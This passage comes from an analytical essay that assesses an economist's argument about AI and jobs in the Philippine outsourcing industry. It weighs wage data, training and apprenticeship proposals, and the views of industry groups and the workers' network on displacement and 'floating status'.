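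The study's period limits what it can show about generative AI, because ChatGPT appeared about two years before the period ended and the pandemic falls in the middle. Something other than AI may explain why pay lagged in exposed occupations. Minimum-wage increases, for example, would mostly raise pay in less exposed jobs. The results also cover whole occupations rather than age groups, so they do not test his claim about new entrants. They do suggest that researchers should look at pay as well as hiring, although the American payroll data show little difference in base pay.

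### The work he expects to last

Punongbayan favours specialised services such as financial analysis and healthcare administration. He writes that these require knowledge of the client's field, sound judgement and safeguards for confidential information, and that chatbots would struggle to replace skilful, trustworthy person-to-person service.

His argument is more convincing about the need for trust than about the need for skill. AI can already do much of the reading and calculation in financial analysis, and it keeps improving. A bank may still want a person who is accountable for the result and bound by a confidentiality agreement. That protects some jobs, but checking and signing an analysis may take fewer people than writing one.

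Many current agents would also need to retrain. Mylene Cabalona, who leads the BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN), told Context that call-centre workers had trained mainly in voice and soft skills such as empathy, which left a large gap between them and people who can work with AI. Ms Guo, an AMRO economist, warned in BusinessWorld that uneven adoption could widen inequality between traditional outsourcing workers and higher-skilled professionals.

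There is little sign yet of a rapid shift to this work. The whole industry grew from 1.82 to 1.89 million workers in 2025, according to CXAP figures in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). Outside the contact-centre segment, employment grew from about 200,000 to 210,000, or 5 per cent, which is half the rate implied by IBPAP's claim of 80,000 new jobs. This split is rough, because CXAP's contact-centre segment also includes finance, accounting and human resources.

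Even rapid growth in specialised services would not by itself help the people Punongbayan is most worried about, because clients who pay for judgement want workers who already have it, and new graduates usually don't. He proposes training and apprenticeships to help them develop it.

### Training and apprenticeships

He starts by asking "upskill into what?" and wants government agencies and IBPAP to identify the tasks employers need done, the skills workers lack and the jobs trainees could realistically get. He wants public money to support training with demonstrated demand, and courses to change as the work changes.

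This requires information that the country does not collect. Antoniades told a roundtable of the labour department's research institute and PIDS that statistics should cover the tasks people do and not just whether they have a job, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (2026). Employers know their own vacancies and could fill part of the gap, but a list of job titles would not be enough. CXAP names AI ethicists and prompt engineers among its emerging roles without saying how many firms intend to hire. A course for AI ethicists would be hard to justify if the entire industry needed only 200.

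Demand may also disappear before the training ends. A course in checking AI output could produce its first graduates just as software takes over the checking, as happened to the quality checker Peregrina. Shorter courses reduce this risk, but they leave less time to teach the banking or healthcare knowledge that specialised work requires.

Punongbayan would judge training by placement, retention and earnings. This is a much tougher test than counting certificates, and it would mean following trainees for a year or more. It also requires a comparison with similar people who did not take the course, which he does not mention even though causal inference is one of his fields. If 70 of 100 trainees find work, but 65 of 100 similar applicants find work without the course, it has helped only five people. If the government pays training providers by results, they also have a reason to admit the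 applicants who need training least.

Earnings are a particularly useful measure here because job placement alone would not show whether training leads to better pay. John Kyle Enero, a vice-president of BIEN, said that outsourcing workers are used to training but that it raises their targets but not their salaries (Guanzon, 2026, *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*).

He also wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships with supervised progression into more demanding work. The main difficulty is cost. Recruits used to learn while doing simple work that clients paid for, such as password resets, which covered much of the cost of training. Once software does that work, the firm has to pay the recruit and a supervisor for months when it may have little to bill to the client. A rival that spent nothing on the training can then offer the newly trained agent slightly more money,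 so each firm would prefer that others do the training.

A subsidy, or a levy on all firms, might solve this problem, but Punongbayan does not say who should pay. Outsource Accelerator mentions an active reskilling programme and a policy framework for training inside companies, which apprenticeships could build on. AI could also reduce the cost if it brings recruits up to standard faster, as the chat tool did. But apprenticeships prepare people for jobs that firms want to fill, so if the industry shrinks, as in IBPAP's downside scenario, firms will have little reason to offer many places.

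### Other positions on displacement

Searches under Punongbayan's name found no published reply to his article, so the views below are about the same question but are not responses to him.

CXAP is more optimistic than Punongbayan, although both draw on much the same figures. Its president, Haidee Enriquez, told Ayeng that growth in 2025 "counters the common notion that AI brings about job displacement". Ayeng also gives the whole industry's growth as 3.7 per cent, which is probably the source of Punongbayan's figure. If so, his comparison with IBPAP's target for 2028 was like for like after all.

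The association argues that AI creates new kinds of jobs, and it has partnered with TESDA, the government's technical training agency, to prepare workers for them. Outsource Accelerator's *Philippine BPO group says AI creates more jobs than it displaces* reports that the association also points to revenue per worker rising from about $20,000 in 2025 to between $21,000 and $22,000 in 2026. The association's own forecasts of $35.7 billion in revenue and 1.73 million workers give only about $20,600 per worker. Higher revenue per worker would still be weak evidence of job creation, because it also rises when firms do the same work with fewer people.

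CXAP's survey of executives is more informative. They ranked workers' readiness as the main obstacle to wider use of AI, ahead of cost. This supports Punongbayan's case for training, though employers have an interest in asking for more trained applicants.

BIEN says displacement has already begun. Enero told Guanzon that the network had documented how plans to introduce AI led firms to put workers on "floating status", which keeps them on the payroll without work or pay. He gave no numbers. The practice could also inflate the headcounts, because a firm that reports everyone on its payroll would count these workers as employed. Enero also complained that AI systems grade agents' work on rigid pass-or-fail rules, which adds pressure and could affect their incentive pay.

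BIEN sees the problem mainly as a lack of bargaining power. Cabalona told Context that firms summarily dismiss workers a client no longer wants, and that only unions could protect them, but the industry has none. In October 2026 the network lobbied for a bill against floating status. Punongbayan says little about who receives the gains from higher productivity. If Epetia and Macarasig are right that pay has grown more slowly in exposed occupations, this omission is significant, because better training would not necessarily change that.

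The June column in The Manila Times describes job displacement that would not appear in official figures. A worker the columnist calls Jose spent more than ten years at a large outsourcing firm. Around 2022, the firm began automating routine reports on agent and team performance. It stopped hiring from outside and moved people between departments. By 2025 it had eliminated half of Jose's department and recorded the job cuts as redundancies. Jose said no company would write "due to AI" on the form it files with the labour department.

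Jose's story fits Punongbayan's expectation that hiring weakens first. It also shows that experience does not always protect workers, since the cuts included established staff who produced reports. But Jose is one anonymous worker, and the automation he describes began before ChatGPT, so some of it was probably ordinary software.

According to PIDS, only 6 per cent of firms surveyed by the labour department's research institute reported cutting staff because of AI. The true share is higher if other companies label their cuts the way Jose's did. The figure would also leave out firms that stopped recruiting, unless they counted that as a reduction.
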